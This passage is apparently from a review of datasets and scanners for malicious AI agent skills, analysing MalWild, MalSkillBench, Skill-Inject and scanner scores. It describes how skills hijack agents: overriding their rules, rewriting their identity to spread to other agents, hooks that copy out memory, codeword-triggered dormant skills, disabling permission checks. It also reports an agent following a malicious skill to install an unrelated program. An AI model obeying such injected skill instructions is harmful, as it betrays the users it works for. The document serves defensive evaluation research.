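$$\frac{1}{\left(\frac{85}{157}\right)^2 + 72\left(\frac{1}{157}\right)^2} = \frac{24{,}649}{7{,}297} \approx 3.4$$

Under this assumption, the set has 73 sources but is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal sources. The true figure is lower because some of the 72 also share a publisher. For MalSkillBench, the equivalent number is at most about 3.0, which it would reach if the two largest accounts contributed equal amounts and the other 48 split the rest equally (calculated).

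This concentration directly affects test scores. Liu and colleagues found that 83 of the 85 template skills both collect credentials and run a remote script, compared with five of the other 72. A scanner that flagged only this combination would catch 88 of the 157 skills, a recall of 56%. Its recall on the 72 skills outside the template would be 7%.

Researchers can reveal this problem by calculating recall separately for each source and averaging the results, which gives each source equal weight. Under the same assumption of 73 sources, the scanner's recall would be about 8%. Both figures are valid, but 8% is a better measure of how well the scanner copes with different attackers, because 56% largely reflects one publisher's output.

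A random split of MalWild would almost certainly put copies of the brand template in both the training and test data, so a detector could score well by memorizing the template. Researchers can prevent this by keeping each group of copies together in either the training or the test data, but only if they have found the groups.

### Data theft and agent hijacking

Liu and colleagues divide malicious skills into two main types. "Data thieves" download and run outside code but do not override the agent's instructions. "Agent hijackers" override the instructions but do not run outside code.

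| Type | Skills in MalWild |
|---|---|
| Data thieves | 110 |
| Agent hijackers | 16 |
| Both | 8 |
| Neither | 23 |

The name "data thief" is slightly misleading, since a skill fits the definition if it runs outside code, whether or not it steals anything. Many of these skills do steal data, but a skill that runs a remote script could do almost anything else.

The template also accounts for much of the imbalance between data thieves and hijackers. At least 75 of the 110 data thieves must come from the template publisher, leaving at most 35 from anyone else. Outside the template, data thieves outnumber hijackers by roughly two to one instead of seven to one (calculated).

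The researchers argue that attackers follow two distinct strategies, because the two techniques occur together less often than chance would predict (odds ratio 0.11, where 1 would mean no association; p < 0.001). But their test treats the 157 skills as independent observations, even though 85 of them are versions of one piece of work.

The paper doesn't show how the 85 template skills divide between the types. If all of them run outside code and none overrides the agent's instructions, the odds ratio among the other 72 skills is 0.46, with a p-value of about 0.2 (calculated), which would be weak evidence of two strategies. If most of the skills that both run outside code and override instructions come from the template publisher, the association among the other skills would be stronger. A test that kept each publisher's skills together could show which is right.

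Reported rates of prompt injection differ widely between wild collections. Guo and colleagues found almost none in their 703 skills, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scanner found it in 91% of their 76 confirmed malicious skills. Both teams collected mainly from ClawHub, so the marketplace is unlikely to explain the gap. The two teams may well have classified the same attack differently. The scanner's definition of prompt injection includes deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose, which could cover a fake prerequisite, but Guo and colleagues count most fake prerequisites as malware delivery.

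### Weaknesses in SKILL.md

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 weaknesses in MalWild's skills, some of which had several. Of these weaknesses, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, 8.5% were in scripts, and the rest were in configuration files and other places. A scanner that examined only scripts would therefore miss most of them.

SKILL.md can contain commands as well as instructions to the agent, so a weakness in the file isn't necessarily a deceptive instruction. Liu and colleagues classify only 209 of the 632 weaknesses as attacks through instructions, so at least 323 (calculated) of those in SKILL.md must be of other kinds, such as a command that downloads and runs a script.

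The 84.2% figure also depends partly on the brand template, whose publisher accounts for 370 of the 632 weaknesses. Among the other 262, the share in SKILL.md could be as low as 62% (calculated), though SKILL.md is probably still the most common place for weaknesses.

### Less common attacks

The rest of the two sets is more varied. Some skills try to hide from the user what the agent is doing. MalWild's email skill, which secretly copies messages to an outside address, also exposes the user's correspondents, who never installed anything. A developer might have written the copying rule to receive copies of their own mail, and SkillsMP could then have indexed the skill. Anyone else who used it would still send their messages to that developer.

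Another MalWild skill is described as making an AI more truthful. It contains five instructions that override the agent's normal rules, along with a statement that nothing can bypass these instructions. Users who worry about unreliable AI are the most likely to install it.

Other attacks change the agent's identity or purpose. Guo and colleagues describe two skills that present the agent as an autonomous being that expands and evolves. A helper script rewrites the agent's prompt to make serving a particular project its purpose. The new prompt includes instructions to collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to those agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the same two skills among their confirmed malicious cases but say the skills take "no malicious action per se". Their paper describes hidden characters in the agent's messages and attempts to defeat its safety rules.

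Some skills use features of the agent program itself, such as hooks. The project-init skill in MalSkillBench uses a hook to fetch remote code in every session. One MalWild skill uses hooks to monitor each action before it happens and send the result to an outside server afterwards. Another hook in the same skill copies out the agent's memory when the session ends. Two more MalWild skills stay inactive until a hook supplies a particular codeword, so an ordinary test would probably not trigger them.

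One planning skill in MalWild sends every request meant for Claude to an outside server, which answers with a different model than the one the user thinks they are using. The server's operator can read everything the user submits, including code and business documents. The skill also turns off the agent's permission checks.

*ClawdPwned* adds two types. One of its named skills puts attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory, where it could influence later tasks. Another uses multiple accounts to manipulate votes on a discussion site. The vote manipulation mainly harms other people on the site, so a definition of malicious that covers only harm to the user would exclude it.

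### Recall on small groups

A scanner's recall is hardest to measure on these less common attacks. Guo and colleagues count only 12 skills (1.7%) that target the agent's identity, goals or rules, and MalWild has 16 agent hijackers. If a scanner caught 12 of the 16, its measured recall would be 75%, but with so few skills its true recall could be quite different.

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values and works reasonably well for small samples. For a measured share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ skills, its limits are

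$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.75$ and $n = 16$, the interval runs from about 51% to 90%. The scanner might miss half of all such attacks or only one in ten. A second scanner that caught 15 of the 16 would have an interval of about 72% to 99%, which overlaps the first, so even a difference of three skills is weak evidence that one scanner is better.

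The calculation also assumes that the 16 skills are independent and correctly labelled. If some have the same author, the real uncertainty is larger. MalSkillBench's 12 skills are not all independent, since the two that rewrite the agent's identity came from the same account. Some labels may also be wrong, since Yang and colleagues' re-review changed the labels of many MalWild skills.

Measuring a recall of 75% to within about five percentage points would take roughly 290 independent hijacking skills. The two wild sets together have 28, or 36 counting the eight MalWild skills that also run outside code.

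## How constructed malicious skills are made

Researchers who need hundreds of independent agent-hijacking skills can't find them on marketplaces, so they make their own. Most other kinds of attack are scarce too. Guo and colleagues sort attacks into 15 behaviours, and only four have at least 15 examples among their samples found in the wild.

Makers of constructed samples usually add an attack to an ordinary skill, called the host. They must also decide how to label the result. The three main constructed sets differ in where their attacks, hosts and labels come from.

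### The 108 cells of MalSkillBench

MalSkillBench has 3,214 generated skills. Guo and colleagues classify each one by what the attack does, where it appears in the skill, and whether it uses code, instructions or both.

Nine of the 15 behaviours harm the user's computer or data:

- sending files to an outside address
- stealing credentials
- running remote code
- installing malware
- surviving a restart
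- opening a remote command line
- encrypting files for ransom
- using the computer's resources, for example to mine cryptocurrency
- gaining higher privileges

A script can do any of these, and so can an agent that follows malicious instructions. The other six behaviours target the agent itself. They replace its role, bypass its safety rules, override its earlier instructions, reveal its operator's hidden instructions, redirect its goal or bias its answers. The researchers treat these six as possible only through instructions.

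| Type of attack | Behaviours | Placements | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9 | A new script; a new function in an existing script; lines inside an existing function; a code block in SKILL.md | 36 |
| Instructions | 15 | A whole skill written around the attack; one to three sentences in an ordinary skill; concealed text | 45 |
| Mixed | 9 | A downloaded file, a configuration file or fetched content that the agent prepares and a script then uses | 27 |

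The number of cells is therefore

$$9 \times 4 + 15 \times 3 + 9 \times 3 = 108$$

Every cell has at least one skill that passed the researchers' tests. The average number of skills per cell ranges from about 11 for ransomware delivered through instructions to about 68 for bypassing safety rules (calculated), though the researchers call the coverage approximately balanced. Results for a single cell can therefore be based on very few samples.

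### Generating and testing the skills

To fill a cell, the generator first retrieves two examples of similar attacks. For the nine behaviours that harm the computer or data, the examples come from a database of 3,026 malicious PyPI packages. For the other six, they come from 20,961 prompts in four public collections of prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules.

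The researchers say the generator uses each example only once, to keep the skills varied. But 2,451 of the candidate skills needed two code examples each, or 4,902 in total (calculated), which is far more than the number of packages. Either the generator reused some examples or the database split packages into several entries.

Next, the generator picks a host from 3,458 popular SkillsMP skills in 12 categories. A language model writes a new skill with the host's name, description and structure, adds the attack, and lists the signs that should appear if the attack works. The researchers used a version of the open model Qwen3.5 modified not to refuse harmful requests, because ordinary models refused most of the work.

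The new skill then goes into a Docker container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The agent receives a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose and has up to six minutes to respond, while monitors record its files, processes and network connections. This avoids a possible weakness of MalWild's sandbox, which may not have run an agent.

A skill passes if a fixed rule finds at least one of the expected signs, or if a second language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judges with at least 70% confidence that an expected behaviour occurred. If it fails, the generator receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. The yields below count a skill as a success if any attempt passed, so first-attempt yields were probably lower.

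| Type of attack | Candidates | Passed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Instructions | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |
| Mixed | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |

### What the yields measure

Guo and colleagues interpret the yields as a measure of how easily each type of attack can be turned into a working skill. They argue that, since every candidate went through the same generation procedure, the differences come from the attacks. However, the tests also differed by attack type. For code and mixed attacks, the fixed rules check for recorded events, such as a connection to an expected address, and a typical passing skill matched six or seven expected signs. For attacks made of instructions, both the rules and the model check the agent's written reply.

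An instruction attack also passes if the agent recognises it and refuses, because the researchers reason that a refusal shows the skill contains something a careful model would object to. A refusal is sensible evidence for a label, but counting refusals as passes means that 75.8% is not the share of instruction attacks that worked. The researchers don't report how many of the 1,300 skills passed this way. They say MalSkillBench admits only skills whose malicious behaviour occurred in the sandbox, which is accurate for the code attacks but too strong for the instruction attacks.

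The text-based test is weakest for the 360 passing skills that use instructions for attacks such as stealing files. An agent that uploaded a file would leave a network record, which the monitors could have checked for. An agent's statement that it has made a "backup" is poorer evidence than that record.

### Skill-Inject

To test whether agents would carry out attacks hidden in skills, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, wrote their own and added them to 23 skills for work such as editing documents, taking payments and handling healthcare tasks. Thirty of the injections are "obvious", meaning an agent should never follow them. Another 41 are "contextual", because whether they are harmful depends on the situation. Pairing the injections with user tasks gives 202 tests.

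One contextual injection tells the agent to upload each edited presentation to a central server as a backup. The researchers test it with two alternative security policies in the agent's instructions. The agent should comply if the policy approves such backups, but complying is a security failure if the policy forbids transfers to unapproved destinations. The researchers consider the result ambiguous if there is no policy. The skill's files are identical in all three cases, so the files alone can't determine the label.

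The injection closely resembles the MalWild presentation skill that secretly uploads the user's file. *Skill-Inject* appeared after MalWild's January crawl, but it cites its first author's 2025 work on malicious instructions in skills. This adds to the suspicion that the MalWild sample was a research demonstration that ended up in a collection of skills from the wild.

Yang and colleagues turned Skill-Inject into a test for scanners. They inserted 36 injections into 20 skills in various combinations to make 100 cases, all labelled malicious, and used the 20 unmodified SKILL.md files as benign cases. If some of the injections are contextual, a scanner has to judge them without the policy that would determine whether they are malicious.

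### SkillTrustBench

The Chinese technology company Tencent and researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built SkillTrustBench. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026), they started with 62,652 real skills from marketplaces and open-source communities, then cleaned the collection, sampled from it and injected attacks to produce 5,520 cases. It is unclear from the announcement who wrote the attacks or whether anyone ran them.

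Each case is labeled malicious, suspicious or benign. Yang and colleagues count 2,783 constructed malicious skills, 37 malicious skills found in the wild and 1,643 benign skills. By subtraction, the remaining 1,057 cases are suspicious.

One of the nine attack categories covers insecure coding, such as passwords written directly into a script. The makers explain that honest developers often write such code. Labelling any of these cases malicious would conflict with definitions that require intent, and a scanner that correctly recognised an honest mistake would lose points.

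Tencent Zhuque Lab also develops the scanner AI-Infra-Guard, which it uses to compare language models on the benchmark. A developer's ideas about attacks tend to shape both its scanner and its test set, so AI-Infra-Guard may have an advantage on this benchmark. The announcement doesn't show how large any advantage is.

| Constructed set | Attack ideas | Host skills | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Malicious PyPI packages and public prompt collections | Popular skills on SkillsMP | The intended attack, confirmed by a test with an agent |
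| Skill-Inject | The researchers | 23 skills for various kinds of work | Fixed for obvious injections; set by a policy for contextual ones |
| SkillTrustBench | Nine attack categories; authors of the attacks not stated | Skills from marketplaces and open-source communities | Malicious, suspicious or safe |

### What construction gains

The maker of a constructed attack knows what it is meant to do and where it is, while reviewers of wild skills have to infer both. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* used Skill-Inject's method to build a set of 762 skills, 139 of them malicious, and divided them into 55,962 labelled passages. Because the location of each injection was known, the paper could check whether its detector had selected the injected passage or had flagged the skill for an unrelated reason.

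Knowing the intended attack doesn't guarantee a correct label. Two reviewers examined 300 of MalSkillBench's generated skills and agreed that every one was malicious and correctly classified, which implies with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the generated skills are mislabelled. But Yang and colleagues found six labelling errors, two of them among the 150 constructed skills they sampled from MalSkillBench. Those two errors may not be in generated skills, because the sample may have included some of the 27 skills that the benchmark took from scanners' test suites.

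Construction also lets evaluators compare a scanner's verdicts on the same skill with and without an attack. If the scanner passes the original host and blocks the version with the attack, the attack must have caused the block, provided the scanner gives consistent verdicts. If it blocks both, it may be reacting to something in the host rather than to the attack.

Guo and colleagues describe MalSkillBench's 4,000 benign skills as matched, but these are ClawHub's most downloaded skills, not the SkillsMP skills used as hosts for the attacks. A classifier trained on the set could learn differences between the two marketplaces instead of signs of an attack. The benign labels are also less certain than the labels on the generated attacks, because they depend on ClawHub's own screening and on the skills' popularity. Adding the 3,458 unmodified hosts would help with the first problem, but someone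 would still have to check that they were benign.

The scanner version of Skill-Inject uses matched hosts, but its malicious and benign cases may differ in which files they include. In 33 of the 100 malicious cases, the injection comes with a helper script, while the benign cases are described as SKILL.md files alone. If that description is accurate, a scanner that flagged every skill with a script would catch those 33 attacks with no false alarms. Copying each host's complete folder into both the malicious and benign versions would prevent this.

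### Distortions with measurements behind them

Generated skills most clearly distort the proportions of attack types. Malware delivery accounts for 87% of MalSkillBench's wild skills but 7% of its generated ones. Attacks on the agent's role, rules or goals account for 2% of the wild skills and 29% of the generated ones (calculated). MalSkillBench does this deliberately to cover rare attacks, but an overall score then gives those attacks more weight than their share of wild skills would.

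A scanner that catches all malware delivery and half of everything else would have a recall of about 53% with the generated proportions and 93% with the wild ones. Reporting recall for each behaviour avoids this problem and lets researchers weight the figures by whatever mix of attacks they expect. However, the wild proportions mostly reflect a few publishers and could change quickly.

MalSkillBench's tests also remove some kinds of attack more often than others. Among the instruction attacks, 89.7% passed when the whole skill was written around the attack, 74.3% when the attack took up a few sentences, and 62.5% when the text was concealed. The skills that passed are ones an agent either followed or recognised as attacks. Keeping the recognised ones could make the set easier for scanners that use language models, but nobody has measured this.

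Repeated attacks make a test set look larger than it is. Skill-Inject's 100 cases are built from 36 injections, so each injection appears almost three times on average. If a scanner caught 75% of 100 independent attacks, the 95% interval for its recall would be about 66% to 82%. If it always gave the same verdict on the same injection, the effective sample would be closer to 36, and the interval would widen to about 59% to 86% (calculated). Yang and colleagues observe that skills within each constructed set resemble one another and that many repeat a few patterns. They offer this as an explanation for differences in scanner scores but do not measure the similarity directly.

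There is some evidence that constructed attacks can be conspicuous. The Locate-and-Judge paper includes a simple test that ranks a skill's passages by how many suspicious keywords they contain. The injected passage ranked first in 10 of 21 constructed skills, even though skills in that collection average about 73 passages. Wild attacks may be just as easy to spot this way, but this can't be checked because no comparable wild set has labels for individual passages.

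### Distortions that remain plausible

Constructed sets may leave out attacks that depend on deceiving a person. MalSkillBench's sandbox contains an agent but no human user, so it can't test whether a skill would persuade someone to paste a command into the Terminal. The generator may still produce such a skill, which could pass if the agent carried out the step or objected to it. But the feedback loop selects attacks for their effect on an agent, whether or not they would fool a person.

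Real attackers can also see which skills attract downloads, reword a skill after a marketplace blocks it, and add malicious code to a skill that has already passed review. MalSkillBench's generator revises a skill only until it passes the sandbox test, and the skill doesn't have to attract users or get past a marketplace's scanner. The resulting attacks may therefore be less persuasive or easier to detect than wild ones, but showing this would require a direct comparison between attacks of the same kind.

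A generated skill has no publisher, so a scanner can't connect it with other skills from the same account. ClawHavoc would have been much harder to recognise as a campaign without such connections. Yang and colleagues had to set aside 42 scanner findings about a skill's source or reputation because their datasets lacked the information needed to check them. Wild datasets can lack this information too, but collectors can save a wild skill's publisher. For a constructed skill, researchers would have to invent an account and a history.

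The generator may also leave traces in the skills it writes. One model wrote all of MalSkillBench's generated skills, with its randomness setting at zero, so they may share phrases or coding habits. Both injections printed in full in *Skill-Inject* send data to the same server. A trained detector could learn such details and only appear to recognise attacks. Researchers could test for this by having the same model rewrite benign skills without adding an attack. If a detector flagged the rewritten skills much more often than the originals, it would be reacting to the generator's style.

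MalSkillBench's generator leaves a more obvious trace, but it is easy to remove. The generator stores the expected signs of each attack in a separate file inside the skill's folder. Anyone testing a scanner has to remove that file first, because it lists what the scanner is supposed to find.

### How realistic borrowed attacks are

Guo and colleagues took many of their attacks from real malware, which is a good reply to the charge that the attacks are artificial. Attackers also reuse malware. The researchers found skills in the wild whose routines for stealing data and credentials closely resemble those in malicious packages, and the calculator skill described earlier reused a package's code almost unchanged.

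The reply is strongest for the 1,914 code and mixed attacks, about 60% of the generated skills. These can keep much of the original malware's behaviour, and the sandbox confirms at least part of it. Another 360 skills (11%) turn behaviour from malicious packages into instructions for an agent. The theft may be realistic, but the package doesn't show how an attacker would phrase the request.

The remaining 940 (29%) draw on the prompt collections. Someone typing a jailbreak prompt wants the model to break its rules, but the publisher of a malicious skill has to mislead an agent working for someone else, preferably without that person noticing. An effective jailbreak prompt may therefore look out of place in a malicious skill.

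Even real malware code needs a new setting when it is put in a skill, because a malicious package typically runs when a developer installs or imports it, whereas the code in a skill often runs because an agent treats it as part of a task. The attacker therefore has to give the agent or user a believable reason to run it. In most of MalSkillBench's wild skills, that reason was a fake prerequisite. None of the benchmark's ten placements specifically represents a fake prerequisite, so a cell can contain malware delivery without the method attackers used most.

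Borrowing behaviours from PyPI packages can't make their frequencies realistic either. The researchers decided how many skills to generate for each cell, and the package database doesn't show how often attackers would use the same behaviours in skills. MalSkillBench's generated attacks are therefore useful for testing whether a scanner can detect a known behaviour in a new format. To find out how closely that format matches real attacks, researchers could mix wild and generated skills with the same behaviour and ask reviewers who don't know their origin to tell them apart.

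## How detector scores change between wild and constructed samples

Published results for wild and constructed skills show how much a scanner's overall score can change with the mix of attacks in the test set.

### VirusTotal's change of rank

Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on all of MalSkillBench. They tested Cisco's Skill Scanner and a scanner from the software company Sentry, each with and without a language model. The table shows the recall of five configurations. The constructed column and Sentry's wild figure are calculated from the published counts and rates.

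| Configuration | 703 wild skills | 3,241 constructed skills | All 3,944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 98.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | 96% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| VirusTotal | 87.9% | 7.2% | 21.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 77.2% | 18.1% | 28.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 74.0% | 89.4% | 86.6% |

VirusTotal ranked ninth of the 12 detectors by recall on the whole benchmark. Its recall was 66.3 percentage points higher on the wild skills alone, where the paper names it and Cisco's scanner as the leaders. Sentry's scanner must have beaten it too, so VirusTotal was third at best, which is still a large rise from ninth. Because the whole benchmark includes the wild skills, the 66.3-point difference understates the gap between wild and constructed skills, which is about 81 points.

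Guo and colleagues attribute the jump to the lack of variety in the wild set, where 609 of the 703 skills deliver malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite. The next table separates those skills from the rest. The last column is calculated.

| Configuration | 609 malware-delivery skills | 94 other wild skills |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 100% | 86% |
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | 97.0% | About 89% |
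| VirusTotal | 99.3% | 14% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 72.9% | 81% |

VirusTotal caught only 13 of the 94 other wild skills, so its high score doesn't come from a general ability to recognise wild attacks.

VirusTotal caught 605 of the wild malware-delivery skills but probably only about three of the 220 generated ones, a figure calculated from its 73.3% recall on malware delivery across the whole benchmark. Its success on the wild skills therefore doesn't come from a general ability to recognise malware delivery. It probably recognised particular files, addresses or programs from known campaigns. Guo and colleagues began their collection with public threat reports, so antivirus companies had already had a chance to study many of the wild attacks, but not the generated skills, which were new.

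VirusTotal's result is therefore good evidence that it can block further copies of a known campaign, but poor evidence about the next one.

### Recall on instruction attacks

MalSkillBench states in its abstract that the strongest scanner reaches 98.4% recall on code attacks but "collapses" on prompt injection. The paper's results don't support this. The 98.4% is the overall recall of Sentry's scanner, which caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, though other scanners' recall did drop sharply on those attacks.

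| Configuration | Code | Mixed | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Cisco's scanner, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 72.0% | 18.7% |

These rates match the published totals only if they cover the generated skills alone (calculated). AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner detected content manipulation least often, catching 35.8% and 32.1% of attacks in which a skill makes the agent give biased or false answers. Guo and colleagues note that benign skills also tell an agent what role to take and how to answer, so a scanner has to determine whether such instructions serve the advertised task.

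Sentry had high recall, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign skills, or 23%, while AI-Infra-Guard flagged 620 and VirusTotal flagged four.

### Six scanners on seven sets

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, four of them with up to three language models, on two wild sets of skills and five constructed ones. The abstract gives the total as 1,147 skills, but the seven sets add up to 1,477, so the abstract's figure is probably a typo.

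The table shows the mean F1 over three runs for the four scanners that can use a language model, all using Qwen3.6. The last row gives the calculated F1 of a scanner that blocks every skill.

| Scanner | MalWild | MalSkillBench, wild | MalSkillBench, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 0.899 | 0.974 | 0.898 |
| SkillSpector | 0.654 | 0.617 | 0.843 |
| skill-vetter | 0.888 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
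| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.729 | 0.891 | 0.853 |
| Blocking every skill | 0.848 | 0.940 | 0.667 |

Yang and colleagues observe that scores on the wild sets tend to be lower and more spread out. SkillSpector fits that description, but the other three scanners scored higher on MalSkillBench's wild skills than on its constructed ones.

Scores also differ greatly between the two wild sets, especially for scanners that use only fixed rules. Without a language model, SkillSpector caught 96% of the malicious skills in MalWild and 41% of those in MalSkillBench's wild set. Cisco's scanner caught 3% and 23%. ClawHub's in-house scanner caught none of the 95 malicious skills in MalWild, 61 of the 148 in MalSkillBench's wild set, and five of the 643 constructed ones (calculated). MalSkillBench's wild skills came from ClawHub, so ClawHub may have written some of its rules in response to those attacks.

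Scores also vary between constructed sets. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught none of the attacks in Skill-Inject, 7.5% of those in a benchmark called OASB and 74.7% of those in SkillTrustBench. OASB's attacks are written in ordinary language instead of code, so fixed rules mostly can't match them. With Qwen3.6, the same scanner caught 96.8% of the OASB attacks.

Some constructed attacks are hard even for the best scanners. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the highest overall F1 in the main test, 0.943, and caught 93% of the malicious skills. Yang and colleagues later ran it on 154 malicious skills from SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark built to test agents, where it missed 109 on average and had an F1 of 0.445. Whether a set is wild or constructed is therefore a poor predictor of how difficult it will be for a given scanner.

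### The score for blocking everything

Most of the F1 values in the table above can't be compared across columns, because the sets contain different proportions of malicious skills. A scanner that blocks everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of malicious skills, $\pi$. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

This score rises as benign skills become scarcer. The table gives it for several test sets that researchers have used.

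| Test set | Malicious | Benign | F1 for blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench, wild (Yang and colleagues) | 148 | 19 | 0.94 |
| Skill-Inject (Yang and colleagues) | 100 | 20 | 0.91 |
| MalWild (Yang and colleagues) | 95 | 34 | 0.85 |
| Any balanced set | 150 | 150 | 0.67 |
| MalWild (*SKILLLITE*) | 157 | 299 | 0.51 |
| SkillSieve's test set | 55 | 335 | 0.25 |

AI-Infra-Guard has a higher F1 on MalSkillBench's wild skills (0.891) than on its constructed ones (0.853). However, blocking everything would score higher than AI-Infra-Guard on the wild skills and far lower on the constructed ones. F1 gives no credit for benign skills that a scanner correctly lets through, so it is a poor measure when a set contains few benign skills. The higher score for blocking everything on the wild set therefore doesn't mean that users would be better off with a scanner that does so.

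Guo and colleagues also tested 11 tools designed for other purposes, including Attention Tracker, which looks for prompt injection in a language model's attention patterns. It flagged all 3,944 malicious skills and all 4,000 benign ones, which gave it an F1 of 66.4%. That is higher than the F1 of eight of the 12 scanner configurations in their main test, including VirusTotal and Snyk Agent Scan.

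At the other end of the table, ClawVet, a rule-based scanner, scored 0.248 on the set that Hou and Yang built to test SkillSieve. A scanner that blocked every skill would have scored 0.247. Weak scanners look good on sets where this baseline is high, and when it is low, it is easy to overlook that a scanner does no better than blocking everything.

The same problem affects comparisons between papers. *SKILLLITE* reports that its own detector has an F1 of 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.966 on SkillTrustBench, but 0.807 on MalWild. The MalWild score is also well below the 0.888 that skill-vetter got on MalWild when Yang and colleagues tested it. But *SKILLLITE* paired the malicious skills with 299 benign ones, while Yang and colleagues used only 34.

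One remedy is to calculate what F1 would be if each set had equal numbers of malicious and benign skills. With recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, it is

$$F_1^{\text{balanced}} = \frac{2r}{1+r+f}$$

By this measure, both detectors score about 0.83 on MalWild (calculated). The comparison is still rough because the two papers used different labels and benign skills. Yang and colleagues use a similar balanced F1 to check whether their samples represent the full datasets, but not for their main results.

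### Recall and false alarms on the same sets

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the proportion of malicious skills, so they show more clearly what changed between the sets. The table lists recall, then the false-positive rate, for the main run with Qwen3.6. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and F1.

| Scanner | MalWild | MalSkillBench, wild | MalSkillBench, constructed |
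|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 92% / 41% | 100% / 42% | 95% / 15% |
| SkillSpector | 48% / 12% | 46% / 16% | 74% / 4% |
| skill-vetter | 87% / 24% | 95% / 5% | 89% / 8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 73% / 29% | 84% / 16% | 86% / 12% |

Cisco's scanner had a higher F1 on MalSkillBench's wild skills than on the constructed ones, although it wrongly blocked nearly three times the share of benign skills in the wild set. Those mistakes hardly affected its F1 because that set had only 19 benign skills. If each set had equal numbers of malicious and benign skills, its F1 would be 0.83 on the wild set and 0.90 on the constructed one.

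Skill-vetter did better on MalSkillBench's wild skills than on its constructed ones by both measures. Its balanced F1 is 0.95 on the wild skills and 0.90 on the constructed ones. The wild skills in that set were therefore easier for at least one scanner, although the evidence on false alarms is limited, because one false alarm among 19 benign skills is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 25%.

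### How hard the benign skills are

The benign skills in both wild sets are unusually hard to classify because an earlier team had labelled all of them malicious. If some of Yang and colleagues' new labels are wrong, a scanner may also lose points for correctly blocking an attack.

The choice of benign skills can change a false-positive rate more than the choice of scanner does. With Qwen3.6, Cisco's scanner blocked none of OASB's 68 benign skills, 15% of those in MalSkillBench's constructed test, 25% in SkillTrustBench and 41% in MalWild (calculated). These figures are not reliable estimates of the false-positive rate across a marketplace, because none of the sets is a random sample of one.

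Results for skillscan-security, a rule-based scanner by the developer Kurt Payne, vary just as widely between papers.

| Test | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and Yang | 100% | 91.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 85.1% | 50.4% |

Hou and Yang tested version 0.7.0, while Yang and colleagues tested version 1.0.0 under a strict policy, so changes to the scanner may explain part of the difference. The tests also used different benign skills. The scanner flagged at least half of the benign skills in all three tests, but a marketplace operator who had read only one of the papers could badly misjudge how many alerts to expect.

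Guo and colleagues chose popular ClawHub skills as their benign cases for two good reasons. Blocking one by mistake affects the most users, and attackers often imitate them. However, all 4,000 had passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal. Skills that VirusTotal flags were therefore less likely to be in the benign set, which may partly explain why it flagged only four of them. Its false-positive rate would probably be higher than the measured 0.1% on a marketplace where no one has screened the skills first.

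### Running wild skills with an agent

In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used skills from ClawHub to test whether scanners recognise malicious skills and, by running the skills with an agent, whether the attacks work. Their benchmark, SkillVetBench, has 78 skills described as confirmed malicious and 22 benign ones.

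A language model first checks each skill for signs of danger. The researchers then install the flagged skills in an isolated copy of OpenClaw, give the agent ordinary and hostile requests, and record its tool calls, file changes and network traffic. The language model flagged all 78 malicious skills, but the sandbox tests confirmed harmful behaviour in only six.

Many of the 78 malicious skills never ran, so 6 in 78 is not the attacks' success rate. To reach the sandbox, a skill also had to be flagged by VirusTotal or ClawHub's scanner. Those two flagged 15 and 29 of the malicious skills, so at most 44 of the 78 could have qualified (calculated). Only three of the 19 prompt-injection skills qualified. The sandbox test therefore missed most of the attacks that the scanners had missed, where testing with an agent could have added the most.

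VirusTotal's recall is 19% (15 of 78) on SkillVetBench, compared with 88% on MalSkillBench's wild skills. Both sets come from ClawHub, but SkillVetBench contains fewer conventional malware installers, and its labels also seem weaker. One of its main examples is a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu that passes users' input to an online service and into the agent's memory without checking it. This is a security weakness, but the paper doesn't show that the developer intended harm, so an antivirus service that doesn't flag such a skill isn't necessarily wrong.

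In one hostile session with the same skill, the agent overwrote the skill's instructions with text from the tester and scheduled ten jobs, each set to run every minute. The tester's request supplied the attack, so the session shows that someone could abuse the skill, but not that the skill would attack a user who made an ordinary request.

Another case, closer to a real attack, involves a skill called update, which claims to check for new versions of a user's skills. Hossain and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Sonnet a routine question about versions. Following the skill, the agent made at least 22 tool calls over about half an hour and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed because the agent lacked administrator rights. Both VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had flagged the skill before it ran, but the agent never received their warnings.

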